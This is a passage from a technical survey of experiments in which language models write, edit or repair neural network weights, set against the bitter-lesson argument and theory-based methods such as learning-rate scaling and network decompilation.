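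score of answer c = the largest value of (kᵢ · q) × (kᵢ · c) over all facts i

where kᵢ lists the concepts in fact i, q those in the question and c those that appear in the answer but not in the question. Multiplying the two matches means that a fact counts only if it has something in common with both the question and the answer.

One of the test questions asks which adaptation helps a bird fly, and the choices are hollow bones, larger feet, bigger eyes and longer beaks. Opus had written "Hollow bones make birds light so they can fly", which shares "bird" and "fly" with the question and "hollow" and "bones" with the first answer. This fact gives hollow bones a score of 70. The best facts for the other answers, which are about webbed feet, owls' eyes and birds' beaks, give only 13 to 22, so the model answers correctly.

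The full model adds smaller contributions from other facts and makes a second pass using concepts from the facts that best matched the question. It also has special rules, such as reversing the scores if the question contains "except" and reducing the score of any answer containing "always" or "never" by a tenth. These extras matter little, since using only the best fact for each answer lowers accuracy from 50.8% to 49.1%.

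Opus then revised the table over several generations without learning which test questions the model got wrong. In each generation, the researchers kept whichever of two versions scored better on a separate set of questions and told Opus only its overall accuracy. The fifth generation reached 54.4%, the best result for any written model in the study. The tables that GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra designed ended at 47.4% and 46.2%.

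| Model | Labelled questions used | Numbers in the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus's table, fifth generation | 10 | 3.35 million | 54.4% |
| Opus's table, first generation | 10 | 0.94 million | 50.8% |
| 15 standard architectures written by Opus, average | 10 | 129 million to 2.6 billion | 43.1% |
| Best small network trained from scratch | 3,358 | 3.34 million | 32.7% |
| Gemma 3 270M, pretrained and then trained on the questions | 3,358 | 268 million | 39.2% |
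| Qwen3.5-0.8B, pretrained and then trained on the questions | 3,358 | 752 million | 82.1% |

Opus could have been repeating test questions from its own training data. Ok and Lee found that about 2% of the test questions closely matched a line in the final table, the same share as among other ARC questions that Opus had not seen during the experiment. Deleting the matching lines lowered accuracy only from 54.4% to 54.3%.

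Opus did much worse with the same kind of facts when it wrote all the weights of a small transformer. It averaged 36.1%, 8 points below what a plain keyword search gets from the sentences Opus had written for it. Ok and Lee suspect that the facts interfere with one another because they share the same weights, whereas each row in the table has its own place. In a related task, Opus had packed about 2,800 answer words into lists of only 58 numbers, and its own tests showed that the resulting overlap lowered its score from 0.37 to about 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

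Gradient descent routinely handles such overlap by adjusting all the weights together until the stored facts disturb each other as little as possible. A designer who writes one fact at a time would have to work out how each one affects all the others. A table avoids this problem, and deleting one of its sentences changes only about one of the 3,530 answers, but it needs new entries for every new fact.

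### Which comparison is fair?

The gap between 54.4% for writing and 32.7% for training mostly measures the value of what Opus already knew. Opus had learned from an enormous amount of text through gradient descent, while the small trained network began with random weights and had only 3,358 exam questions from which to learn both English and science.

Qwen3.5-0.8B also learned from a large body of text before it saw the exam questions, so it is a better match for Opus's knowledge, and it scored almost 28 points higher than the table. However, it is more than 200 times as large. Gemma 3 270M, which is 80 times as large as the table, scored 15 points lower than the table despite its pretraining. Writing a table might be a good method for models of only a few million numbers.

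The fairest comparison would probably be with a network as small as the table, trained on practice questions that Opus wrote. Opus could write many thousands of them, which would give gradient descent access to the same knowledge as the table. The study trained its small networks only on the exam questions, so its results don't show which would do better.

If the aim is simply to get the best model, training is clearly better than writing the weights. Qwen3.5-2B, a pretrained model with 1.9 billion weights, answers 91.0% of the questions without further training. Opus is far more capable and must know the answers to nearly all of them, yet it could get only part of this knowledge into a table. This fits the idea that a trained network may be able to use knowledge that it can't write down.

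### A neural network or an old knowledge system?

Ok and Lee count the table as a model with written weights because it consists of numbers and a fixed series of operations on them. They also point out that a similar formula can describe a transformer layer, which compares an input with stored keys and uses the best matches to determine the output. Unlike the transformer layer, the table uses keys that rarely overlap and keeps only the best few matches.

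In other respects it resembles the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which answered questions using facts and rules that people typed in. The greater weight for rare words comes from search engines, and the rules for "except" and "never" are ordinary hand-written ones. Ok and Lee acknowledge that the writers may have chosen this design because it was familiar, since one writer called a similar search method the classic baseline for ARC. When Ok and Lee forbade Opus to store facts as rows, it built another kind of lookup memory, which used over 100 times as many numbers and scored 45.6%.

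Whatever the table is called, it is what Sutton meant by building in knowledge, because a designer stated every fact in it. Like the old systems, it doesn't extend to questions its makers hadn't prepared for. Without changes, Opus's final table scored 50.1% on another set of school science questions, but about 26% on MMLU, a harder and much broader exam on which guessing gets 25%.

The experiment is also a small trial of Patel's suggestion that cheap AI labour could revive hand-built AI. The final table contains nearly 11,000 written lines, and producing all five generations took only about $144 worth of Opus's time, so a much larger effort might get further. But accuracy levelled off over the generations for all three writers, and missing facts explain only some of the mistakes. For 45% of the harder questions, Opus's first table contained a fact that linked the question to the right answer,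 but another fact gave a wrong answer a higher score. These were about two-thirds of the harder questions that the table got wrong. Adding more sentences would not reliably fix them, because the model would still choose between facts by counting shared concepts, which doesn't take the question's meaning into account.

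## Can a trained model be improved by editing its weights?

Editing a trained network requires a designer to supply much less than writing all the weights from scratch, because training has already given the network its knowledge and skills. Opus 5.5 couldn't write a table that answered science questions as well as a small pretrained model, but it might be able to find and fix a fault in such a model. If that works well, a superintelligence could train a network once and then improve it by reasoning, which would be a partial exception to the bitter-lesson argument.

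### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

People edited language models years before language models did. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME, short for rank-one model editing, which changes a single fact in a trained transformer. It treats one of the transformer's feedforward layers as a memory. The last matrix of the layer, W, receives a list of numbers k that identifies a subject and returns a list Wk that carries facts about it. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the method goes through three steps:

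1. Run the model on several sentences that mention the Eiffel Tower, and average the lists that reach W to get k.
2. Use gradient descent to find an output v that makes the model name Rome as the tower's location.
3. Change W as little as possible so that it returns v when it receives k.

In its simplest form, the last step is

new W = W + (v − Wk) kᵀ / (k · k)

where kᵀ is k written as a row. Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v. For any other input q, the output shifts by (v − Wk) times (k · q)/(k · k), so a subject whose list has nothing in common with k keeps its facts, while one that overlaps by half gets half of the change. ROME's full formula uses statistics about other inputs to reduce these side effects. Its successor, MEMIT, spreads the changes over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once.

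Gradient descent still does the hardest part here, which is finding what the memory should return, so Fan and colleagues classify these methods as involving training.

Later tests exposed several weaknesses. Peter Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that the layer where a fact seemed to be stored was a poor guide to which layer to edit. The same year, Roi Cohen and colleagues found that editing a fact often failed to change other facts that depend on it. For instance, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should also say that the tower is in Italy. In 2024 Akshat Gupta and colleagues found that after many successive edits with either method, models gradually forgot earlier edits and other knowledge, then broke down abruptly.

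New facts do less damage if they are stored separately. *A Language Model Architecture Whose Initial Weights an LLM Can Write* (Kim) describes a model with a separate layer for edits, which adds a fact in 12 milliseconds without training. After 10,000 successive edits, the model answered 99.9% of the questions about them correctly and gave the same answers as before to 98.2% of unrelated questions. A model given ordinary further training on the same facts recalled at most 36.3% of them, and its general predictions were ruined. Direct editing can therefore clearly beat gradient descent for isolated facts that arrive one after another, though a layer of this kind works more like a database than like the rest of a language model.

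### A small model that couldn't stop thinking

The best-known weight edit made by a language model fixed a fault in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open model from Alibaba. The model can reason at length before it answers, but when it does, it tends to repeat the same few lines, a problem Alibaba warns about. Before the edit, 93% of its answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, hit the 32,768-token limit.

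Takehi and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen better at maths. The prompt mentioned looping as a possible cause but gave no fix. Astra could analyse and change the weights in Python and run up to 50 forward passes, each on a batch of problems or texts, but it was not allowed to compute gradients.

*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) describes how Astra measured what changes inside Qwen when its reasoning loops. As a transformer processes a token, each layer adds its output to a running total, which is a list of 1,024 numbers in Qwen. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each containing a piece of reasoning that made progress and a version of it that looped. It ran them through Qwen and averaged the running totals separately for the looping and productive texts. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction u in which the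 running total moves when Qwen loops.

Astra then edited the last feedforward matrix in layers 15 and 19. Each matrix has 3,584 columns, and the layer's output is a weighted sum of them. A column w pushes the model towards looping by the amount u · w, and the edit changes it to

w − α (u · w) u

If a column pushes by 0.2, setting α to 1 reduces the push to 0. Setting α to 6 makes it 0.2 − 1.2 = −1.0, so the column now pushes away from looping, five times as hard as before. Astra tried several versions on practice problems:

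| Edit to layers 15 and 19 | Accuracy on practice problems |
|---|---|
| None | about 9% |
| All columns, α = 1 | 33% |
| All columns, α = 2 | 43% |
| All columns, α = 3 | 48% |
| A random direction instead of u | 12.5% |
| The 64 columns per layer that push hardest, α = 6 | 55% |

Astra chose the last version. With 1,024 numbers in each column, it covers 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the model.

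| Test | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that hit the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

Astra had worked only on maths, so Qwen's improvement at following instructions is good evidence that Astra had fixed a general fault and not just tuned Qwen to one kind of problem.

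It is less clear how reliably Astra can do this. Maier points out that each allowance of forward passes had only one run, and that more passes didn't always help. With 25 passes, Qwen scored just 14.1% on MATH-500. It scored 39.9% on IFEval, compared with 49.0% in a run with 10 passes.

Astra also tried to improve Google's Gemma 3 270M, a smaller model that rarely loops. Gemma's maths score went from 6.8% to at most 7.7%. Takehi and colleagues concluded that their edits could remove an obstacle to using an ability the model already had, but couldn't add a new ability.

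### What the unedited model could already do

Qwen ships with long reasoning switched off. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an independent test in which the unedited model scored 44 to 52% on MATH-500 in that mode, with the same token limit. Radar Digital's *GPT-6 Astra fixes Qwen flaw without retraining at MIT* (2026) attributes the 44% to an audit by the researcher Carlos Toledo, and cautions that other generation settings differed too. Still, someone who only wanted better maths scores could have got most or all of the improvement by changing the settings. The edit made Qwen's long reasoning usable, but didn't lift Qwen much above what it could already do with long reasoning off.

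Other critics object to calling this a new skill. Honnibal notes that Astra read raw weights only in the experiments on small networks, while for Qwen it wrote Python programs and ran the model, as human engineers do. Goedecke says he would have tried nearly the same procedure. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW and colleagues at UC San Diego, 2026) identifies the edit as a case of activation steering, an established technique that pushes a model's running list in a chosen direction while the model works. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that steering and weight changes are equivalent to a first approximation, so the same correction can be made either way.

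These criticisms make Astra's work less novel, but a known technique is still an exception to the bitter-lesson argument if reasoning alone gets better results from it than training would. Two follow-up studies tested how much the reasoning contributed.

### Eight hours of trial and error, or two minutes of optimization

Astra found the direction u in about 15 minutes. Choosing the columns and the strength of the edit then took it about 8 hours and 28 forward passes. Barry noticed that this second step is a linear program, a standard optimization problem with a linear objective and linear constraints.

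The edit needs one number per column, which says how much of u to add to it. Call the list of these numbers v. If h lists how active each column is at some token, the edit adds (v · h) times u to the running list. Barry recorded h at many tokens in Qwen's own output and set these conditions:

- At tokens deep inside a loop, v · h should be no higher than some negative number −δ, so that the edit pushes firmly away from looping.
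- At tokens in productive reasoning, v · h should stay between −ε and ε for some small ε, so that the edit changes little.
- The sum of the absolute values of v should be as small as possible.

No v satisfies all the conditions at every token, so the solver allows some violations but penalizes them. The last condition sets most of v to zero, which also determines which columns to change. Barry kept the 8 most important columns in each layer and solved the problem again for only those columns.

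| Version of Qwen | MATH-500 | GSM8K | IFEval | Weights changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.0% | 14.1% | 22.9% | none |
| Linear program with an automatic direction | 47.8% | 65.4% | 60.4% | 16,271 |
| Linear program with Astra's direction | 51.7% | 69.6% | 59.7% | 16,291 |
| Astra's edit | 50.9% | 68.2% | 61.9% | 130,188 |

With an eighth of the changed weights, the linear program does about as well as Astra. Each solution takes about a minute with a solver that Barry wrote for graphics chips. (A standard solver took over 20 minutes.)

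So for the long part of the job, optimization was much faster than a frontier model's reasoning and just as good. But it only had to find 3,584 numbers per layer, in a model with about 800 million weights. Knowing that looping has a direction, and that changing two particular layers can counter it, made the problem this small. Barry used the layers Astra had chosen, and the linear program would have been much harder to set up without a finished edit to study.

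Astra's examples helped too. When Barry replaced them with Qwen's real output, sorted by a simple repetition detector, for the automatic direction, the MATH-500 score fell by about 4 points. ZhiW also found that Astra's short invented texts gave a substantially better direction than Qwen's own output, probably because each invented pair differs in little except the looping, whereas real looping and productive passages differ in many other ways. ZhiW then improved the edit by training the part that sets its strength.

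Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, tested gradient descent on the same fault. Syed trained only the weights with the largest gradients, between 140 and 139,750 of them, on Qwen's own correct answers to other problems. Training took 2 to 9 minutes on one GPU, and 50 examples were enough. The table gives the share of MATH-500 problems that the models finished and answered correctly.

| Version of Qwen | Limit of about 4,000 tokens | Limit of about 32,000 tokens |
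|---|---|---|
| Astra's edit | 6.7% | 52.1% |
| Syed's trained edit, full strength | 39.5% | about 46% |
| Astra's edit plus Syed's at half strength | not given | 62.2% |

Training took far fewer resources than Astra's edit and did better at every token limit up to 16,000, but Astra's edit did better at the longest limit. Combining them worked better than either alone and used half as many tokens as Astra's edit, so the two probably correct partly different causes of looping. By reasoning, Astra found something useful that this small amount of training missed, although training for longer or training more weights might have found it too.

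### Can a model repair itself?

Fan and colleagues had models edit themselves, whereas in the Qwen experiment a frontier model edited a much weaker one. They also blocked gradients and optimizers. Earlier self-improving systems, such as the one in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025), wrote their own training data and used gradient descent to update their weights.

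The experiment used Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights. Each model received its own graded answers to practice maths problems and could read and change its weights with up to 200 runs of Python code. It also had 20 forward passes to compare its edited and unedited versions on the same problems with the same random numbers.

One task had a fault with a known cause. The researchers filled 8 rows of one matrix in a copy of the model with random numbers about 200 times as large as the usual weights, which reduced the 27B model's accuracy from 58.5% to zero. The undamaged model then had to repair the copy, using only measurements from the copy and the information that some values were corrupted.

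The 27B model first edited the earliest layers, but those edits failed. It then compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median. The largest weight was 1,397 times the median in layer 30, and at most 163 times the median in every other matrix. The model capped the size of the weights at 15 times the median in the layer 30 matrix and 19 others, and accuracy rose to 33.0%.

Fan and colleagues then tested the parts of this repair separately. Changing only the layer-30 matrix brought accuracy to 55.0%, close to the original model's, while changing only the other 19 matrices left the copy broken. The model had found the right cause, but its changes to healthy matrices lowered accuracy by 22 points. The repair made the noise in the damaged rows small enough to be harmless but did not recover the lost weights, since the new values are unrelated to the original ones. Across six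 tests with images, which the model had not used during the repair, accuracy rose from 7.3% to 70.2%.

This is a good demonstration of diagnosis, but the fault is easy to find with the right statistic. A short program that flags extreme weights could also find it.

The other task was to improve the undamaged model. With a limit of 4,096 tokens per answer, the 27B model failed to finish 80.5% of its answers, but 96% of those it finished were correct. The model's first successful edit weakened one direction in layer 8 by 5% and raised accuracy on 490 new problems from 57.2% to 58.3%. In a later series, the researchers' software tested each edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. The model submitted an edit in three of the first eight sessions and withdrew in the other five. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 points, to 63.8%.

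That edit adds 0.5 to one setting in every layer of a certain type, which makes those layers forget earlier text faster. The model could test up to four candidates at once, so this looks as much like tuning a setting by trial and error as like working out what the weights should be. Each session started from the original weights, and the best edit replaced the earlier ones rather than building on them, so the series does not yet show self-improvement that compounds.

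| Model | Accuracy before and after editing itself | Damaged copy before and after repair |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | no edit | no edit |
| 4B | withdrew its edits | 0% to 0% |
| 9B | 47.5% to 0% | 0% to 0% |
| 27B | 57.2% to 63.8% in the best session | 0% to 33.0% |

The smaller models mostly guessed. The 4B and 9B models added random noise to their weights and guessed again when a test showed harm. The 27B model measured differences between its finished and unfinished answers and dropped edits that failed. But its gains came from sessions where a lower token limit allowed more tests. At the limit that all four sizes shared, it withdrew its edit too. The repair of the damaged copy is therefore better evidence that scale matters than the 6.6 points are.

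### A broader test

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) uses 42 tasks to test how broadly language models can work on weights. Scores run from 0 to 1 and depend mainly on how much an agent achieves, with a penalty for damage to the network's other abilities. For example, a 10-point drop in those abilities cuts the score by a fifth. The rules limit forward passes and forbid gradient descent so that agents can't succeed by repeated trial and error.

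| Track | Number of tasks | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading what a network does | 10 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| Repairing a network | 13 | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.57 (9 tasks) | 0.19 |
| Recognizing impossible edits | 5 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Writing a network from zeros | 6 | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.00 |
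| Compressing a network without data | 8 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The best agents did well at reading small networks and at writing small game players, but did much worse at repairs. Four of the repair tasks involved reasoning loops like Qwen's. Opus scored above zero on three of these and Sonnet on one, while Haiku and DeepSeek failed all four. GPT-6.1 Sol did not attempt them, so its repair score is based on a different, perhaps easier, set of tasks. When the network was a language model, no agent's repair came close to one fitted by gradient descent.

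Astra, which had fixed Qwen, was not among the agents. The scores are also lower bounds, because the monitoring software flagged some runs, including 11 of Opus's 77, and flagged runs count as zero until someone reviews them, which nobody had done. For half of the tasks, the known solution relies on something the agents didn't have, such as gradients. Still, the low repair scores fit the uneven results of Astra's runs with fewer forward passes. Without enough chances to test an edit, language models often can't predict what it will do to a large network.

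The track on impossible edits tested whether agents could tell difficult but feasible edits from impossible ones. The feasible edits unblocked an ability the network already had, while the impossible ones needed knowledge it had never acquired. The Claude models did no better than guessing. A designer with this weakness could waste a lot of effort on edits when the network needed more training.

### Edits that added something new

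The strongest case of an edit that added an ability involves a simulated car that has to back up and then jump off a ramp to get over a strip on the ground. Takehi and colleagues trained its controller with PPO for about a billion steps. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *GPT-6 Astra爆改Qwen大脑* (2026) that the car drove straight up the slope and got stuck. It failed in all 256 test episodes.

Astra received the controller's 171,664 weights, a description of the task and a recording of one failure. In a single reply, without running any code, it changed about 6,000 of the weights (3.5%). The car then backed up, jumped and succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes.

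This controller had never shown the behaviour it needed, whereas Qwen could already solve many of its maths problems. Gradient descent probably missed the behaviour for a reason similar to why it struggles with parity. Reversing takes the car away from its goal and helps only if the right jump follows, so small changes to the controller give little sign that reversing is useful. A designer who knows some physics can see the whole manoeuvre at once. However, this was only one edit on one level, and the MIT team's PPO training may have been poor here, as it probably was for Breakout.

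Oksanen (2026), in *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*, tried a similar repair on a real machine. PPO had trained a 253-weight network to steer a simulated tractor that responded quickly. The network then had to work on a research tractor that responded more slowly. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable each got a description of the tractor and 25 simulated test drives. Both produced controllers that steered the real tractor without human intervention. Gradient descent reached higher accuracy but needed far more simulation.

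Only one of the two language models edited the trained tractor network; the other replaced it. Oksanen cites another study in which Astra likewise rebuilt the strategies of trained game players, while Opus 5.5 made small changes. A rebuilt controller is closer to a network with written weights than to an edited one, so its success is weak evidence about whether reasoning can build on what a network learned in training.

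The successful additions were all easy to state. One sentence is enough to tell a driver to reverse before the jump, or to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. AI agents have attached calculators to small language models, and programmers have known for decades how to specify what a calculator does. Gemma lacked skill at mathematics, and nobody knows how to express that skill in a few sentences or in 131,072 numbers.

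## Can understanding let a designer skip the search?

Nobody can express skill at mathematics as a list of weights, but that may only be because the science of neural networks is young. Builders once had to put up a beam to see whether it was thick enough, and engineers now calculate the thickness. Someone who takes this view can accept all of Sutton's history and say that researchers lost to search because they didn't understand what they were building. On this view, a superintelligence with a real theory of neural networks could calculate what people now find by trial and error.

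Such a theory exists for a single neuron. Gradient descent would eventually bring the weights of the AND neuron to 0.5, 0.5 and −0.25. Least squares, a method more than 200 years old, gives the same numbers in one calculation. When the inputs vary independently, as they do here, each weight is the covariance of its input with the right answer, divided by the variance of the input. The product of x₁ and the answer averages 1/4 over the four cases, while x₁ averages 1/2 and the answer averages 1/4. The covariance is therefore 1/4 − 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. The variance of x₁ is 1/4, so w₁ = 1/2, and w₂ is the same. The bias makes the average output equal the average answer, so b = 1/4 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1/4.

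The calculation uses the four examples but involves no search. So the reply requires only that a superintelligence could calculate weights from data, not that it could do without data. Nobody has a formula like this for networks with several layers, where the output depends on products of weights from different layers. For those networks, theory has mostly supplied numbers that people need before training starts.

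### How large the starting weights should be

If the random starting weights are much too large or too small, a deep network may never learn anything. A short calculation gives the right size.

Suppose a neuron has n inputs, each about 1 in size, and multiplies them by random weights that are as often negative as positive. The products partly cancel when the neuron adds them up, so if a typical weight has size σ, a typical sum has size σ√n. To keep the sum about as large as the inputs, σ must be 1/√n, which is 0.01 for a neuron with 10,000 inputs. With σ = 0.02, every layer would double the numbers that pass through it, and after 50 layers they would be about 10¹⁵ times as large. With σ = 0.005, they would shrink by the same factor. Many networks also replace negative sums with 0, which halves the average square, so σ should then be √(2/n), or about 0.014.

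In *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, Kalra and Barkeshli (2026) describe the general condition that the numbers inside the network must neither grow without limit nor shrink toward zero as its layers get wider. This gives one constraint per layer. In a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 neurons, the theory determines the typical size of the 100 million weights, but a random number generator picks each one.

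### Settings that carry over from a small model to a large one

People must also choose the learning rate before training. This number multiplies the gradient at each step and so determines how far the weights move. A rate that is too low wastes computation, and one that is too high can make the error grow. Researchers usually find a good rate by trying several, but they can't do that with a model that takes months to train.

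Copying the best rate from a smaller model doesn't work under the usual settings. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Tensor Programs V*, found that the best rate for a simple image network shifted by roughly a factor of ten as its layers grew from 256 neurons to 8,192. They explain the cause with a toy network that has one input x, n hidden neurons and one output:

output = (v₁u₁ + v₂u₂ + … + vₙuₙ) x

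Under the usual settings, each u starts at about 1 in size and each v at about 1/√n, with random signs, so the sum starts at about 1 however wide the network is. When two weights multiply each other, the gradient entry for one is proportional to the other. A step of gradient descent therefore adds θu to each v and θv to each u, where θ is a number that depends on the error and the learning rate. The new sum contains the term

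θ (u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²)

Squares are never negative, so these terms can't cancel, and they add up to about θn. So one step changes the output more in a wider network.

The remedy is to start each v at about 1/n, divide the learning rate for the v's by n and multiply the rate for the u's by n. The two updates then change the sum by about θ each, whatever the width. For x = 1 and θ = 0.01, the first step changes the output by these amounts:

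| Hidden neurons | Usual settings | Scaled settings |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2.6 | 0.02 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 0.02 |
| 8,192 | 82 | 0.02 |

Lowering the learning rate for the whole network would also prevent the explosion, but the u's would hardly change in a wide network. In a language model, this happens to the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. So Yang and colleagues worked out a separate scaling for each kind of layer.

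Their rule determines how the settings should change with width, but not what they should be. A designer still has to search for those values, though now on a small model. Yang and colleagues tuned the settings for a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights on a model with 40 million, which had the same number of layers but was a sixteenth as wide. They trained the small model 467 times with random settings, and 101 of the runs diverged. The search took about 7% as much computation as training the large model once. The same runs on the large model would have taken nearly 11 times as much computation as training it once.

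The tuned model did better than the published model of the same size on most tests and was comparable to one twice as large. It also used more precise numbers and a different way of representing word positions, which may explain some of the gain.

The random search settled on a learning rate of 0.006 and starting weights 2.5 times the default size. So even for the starting weights, whose proportion to 1/√n came from theory, the constant factor was found by trial and error.

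Later work has extended the rule. In *Let's Scale Step by Step* (2026), the best learning rate for a model with 0.24 billion weights was also the best for one with 8 billion. Yang and some of his colleagues had argued that settings could not truly carry over between models with different numbers of layers. *Don't be lazy* (Dey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) carried them over between models with 2 to 128 layers, mainly by scaling down each layer's contribution in proportion to the number of layers. For models with 1.9 billion weights, this saved 12% of the computation at the best shape and 34% at 179 layers. However, *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) points out that the original rule doesn't directly cover training on more data, which large models usually require.

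It is also unclear how much of the success comes from understanding. The derivation assumes few training steps compared with the width of the network, a fixed amount of data, and updates that line up fully with the numbers they act on. Kalra and Barkeshli note that none of these assumptions holds in practice. They tested all 16 combinations of the four differences between the usual settings and the rule, and nearly all the benefit came from giving the word embeddings a higher learning rate. The theory had led to a good recipe, but it took experiments to find which part mattered. The first formal proof that learning rates carry over between widths came only in 2026, and it covers only linear networks, according to *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026).

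Yang and colleagues also point out that if the small model computed nearly the same function as the large one, nobody would need to train the large one. So as networks get wider, the best settings must stabilize long before the function does. They call the settings a "coarse" quantity and the function a "fine" detail. Their theory deals with coarse quantities, not the fine detail contained in the 6.7 billion weights.

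### Programs recovered from trained networks

Understanding can also come after training. If someone can work out the algorithm a trained network uses, nobody needs to train a network for that task again.

Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this for small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a list of numbers as memory. For each task, their system trains the smallest network it can find that makes no mistakes, then rewrites the network as a Python program. One task is to add two binary numbers, starting from the last digits:

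1. The system records the network's memory at 10,000 moments. The records form four tight clusters, so the memory amounts to two bits.
2. It makes a table of how the two bits follow from their previous values and the next digit of each number.
3. It looks for the shortest logical formula that reproduces the table.

The resulting program computes two bits from the previous carry and the two new digits. One is the new carry, which is 1 if at least two of those three are 1. The other is the next digit of the answer, which is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. This is the column addition taught in school, done in binary. The researchers then proved that the program adds binary numbers of any length correctly, which no number of test sums could have established.

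The system solved 32 of 62 tasks in this way. GPT-4 Turbo, which had to guess the program from examples, solved 30, and missed 13 of those that the system solved. Current language models would probably do much better than GPT-4 Turbo did in early 2024. The system's 30 failures matter more for the bitter lesson. Michaud and colleagues had kept only tasks that a network could learn perfectly, so training had solved all 62, but the system could turn only about half of those solutions into programs. It often failed because the network had stored information as continuous quantities, for example when the task was to report which number had appeared most often.

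Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, do something similar for small transformers, using a variant of the language that Tracr compiles. A complete translation gets exponentially longer with each layer, so they delete every part that doesn't affect the transformer's answers. They find these parts by attaching a switch to each part of the transformer and training the switches by gradient descent. The method often produces a short program for transformers that also work on inputs longer than those they trained on. It fails for transformers that don't, probably because they have no simple program inside them.

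Language models can do some of this analysis too. GPT-5.6 Sol can't write a good Breakout network, but Goworek and colleagues found that it could translate Astra's into an exactly equivalent program. That network was planned from the start, though. When the researchers instead trained networks on three games of their own design, Astra could work out from the weights where objects were on the board, but mostly missed how the games worked, such as what each action did.

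Michaud's and Huang's methods both start from a network in which training has already found the algorithm. As with the curve detectors that researchers rebuilt by hand, a designer who understands the algorithm can avoid repeating the search, but still needs the original one.

### Is editing weights like predicting how proteins fold?

One participant in the 2023 debate about seed AI expected AI to become good at predicting the effects of weight edits, as it had with protein folding. An AI with this skill might then build new reasoning abilities directly into a network.

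A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. For decades, biologists had to determine these shapes through slow experiments, because simulating the folding atom by atom took too much computation. In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted many shapes about as accurately as experiments could measure them. The effects of weight edits might likewise seem too complicated to work out until someone builds the right predictor.

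But AlphaFold is itself a trained network. It learned from well over 100,000 protein structures that biologists had already determined, and nobody derived its weights from physics. Its designers built in some knowledge, such as the fact that rotating a molecule doesn't change its shape. In AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, they dropped this symmetry and trained the network on randomly rotated examples instead. The symmetry is exactly true and easy to state, so it is about as safe as built-in knowledge can be, yet the designers found they could do without it. This doesn't prove that building it in had been harmful, since AlphaFold 3 changed much else as well. And in Cranmer's experience with lattice field theory, built-in symmetries were essential.

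The analogy therefore gives some reason to think that a superintelligence could predict the effects of edits, and that it would train a predictor to do so.

Data for such a predictor would be easy to collect, since finding out what an edit does only requires running the network. It would be harder to make the predictor work for more than one network. Proteins all obey the same physics, but the weight in a given position can do different things in different networks. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* that if two neurons in a layer trade places and keep their connections, the network computes exactly the same function. A layer of 32 neurons, like those in Astra's game players, has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders. Researchers can design predictors that ignore the order, but separately trained networks may also differ in what their neurons compute.

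The gradient predicts the effect of very small edits almost perfectly, so a learned predictor would be useful only if it were accurate for large edits and took less computation than trying them out. Another participant in the debate doubted that anyone could get the information in a gradient update without computing the gradient or doing something equivalent. This is plausible if the right update depends on facts in the data, but less so for an edit like the one that made the simulated car reverse before its jump, where Astra already had the knowledge it needed.

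### Networks trained to produce weights

A more direct approach is to train a network, called a hypernetwork, that takes a description of a task and outputs the weights of a network to perform it. The 1991 design in which one network set another's weights was an early example.

*Program-as-Weights* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to tasks that are easy to describe but hard to program, such as deciding whether an email is urgent. A model with 4 billion weights, called the compiler, takes the description as input and produces an adapter in a single forward pass. The adapter is a set of about 38.5 million extra weights that specializes a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, for the task. This takes 2.3 seconds and requires no gradient steps on the small model.

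For a new task, the compiler sets all 38.5 million weights by computing only about 25,000 numbers. Its training also produced 64 standard patterns for each half of an adapter matrix, and the numbers specify how much of each pattern to use for the seven kinds of matrix in each of the 28 layers.

The gradient steps happened earlier, when Zhang and colleagues trained the compiler on 10 million examples written by GPT-5.2, each with a task description, an input and the right output. The compiler produced an adapter, the small model used it to answer, and the error flowed back through the small model into the compiler.

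On descriptions the compiler had not seen in training, the adapted small model gave the exact reference answer 73.8% of the time. The same model without an adapter scored 9.8% when simply given instructions, and Qwen3-32B, which is about 50 times as large, scored 68.7%. On 1,618 descriptions submitted by users, the adapted small model scored 50.7% and the large one 51.9%.

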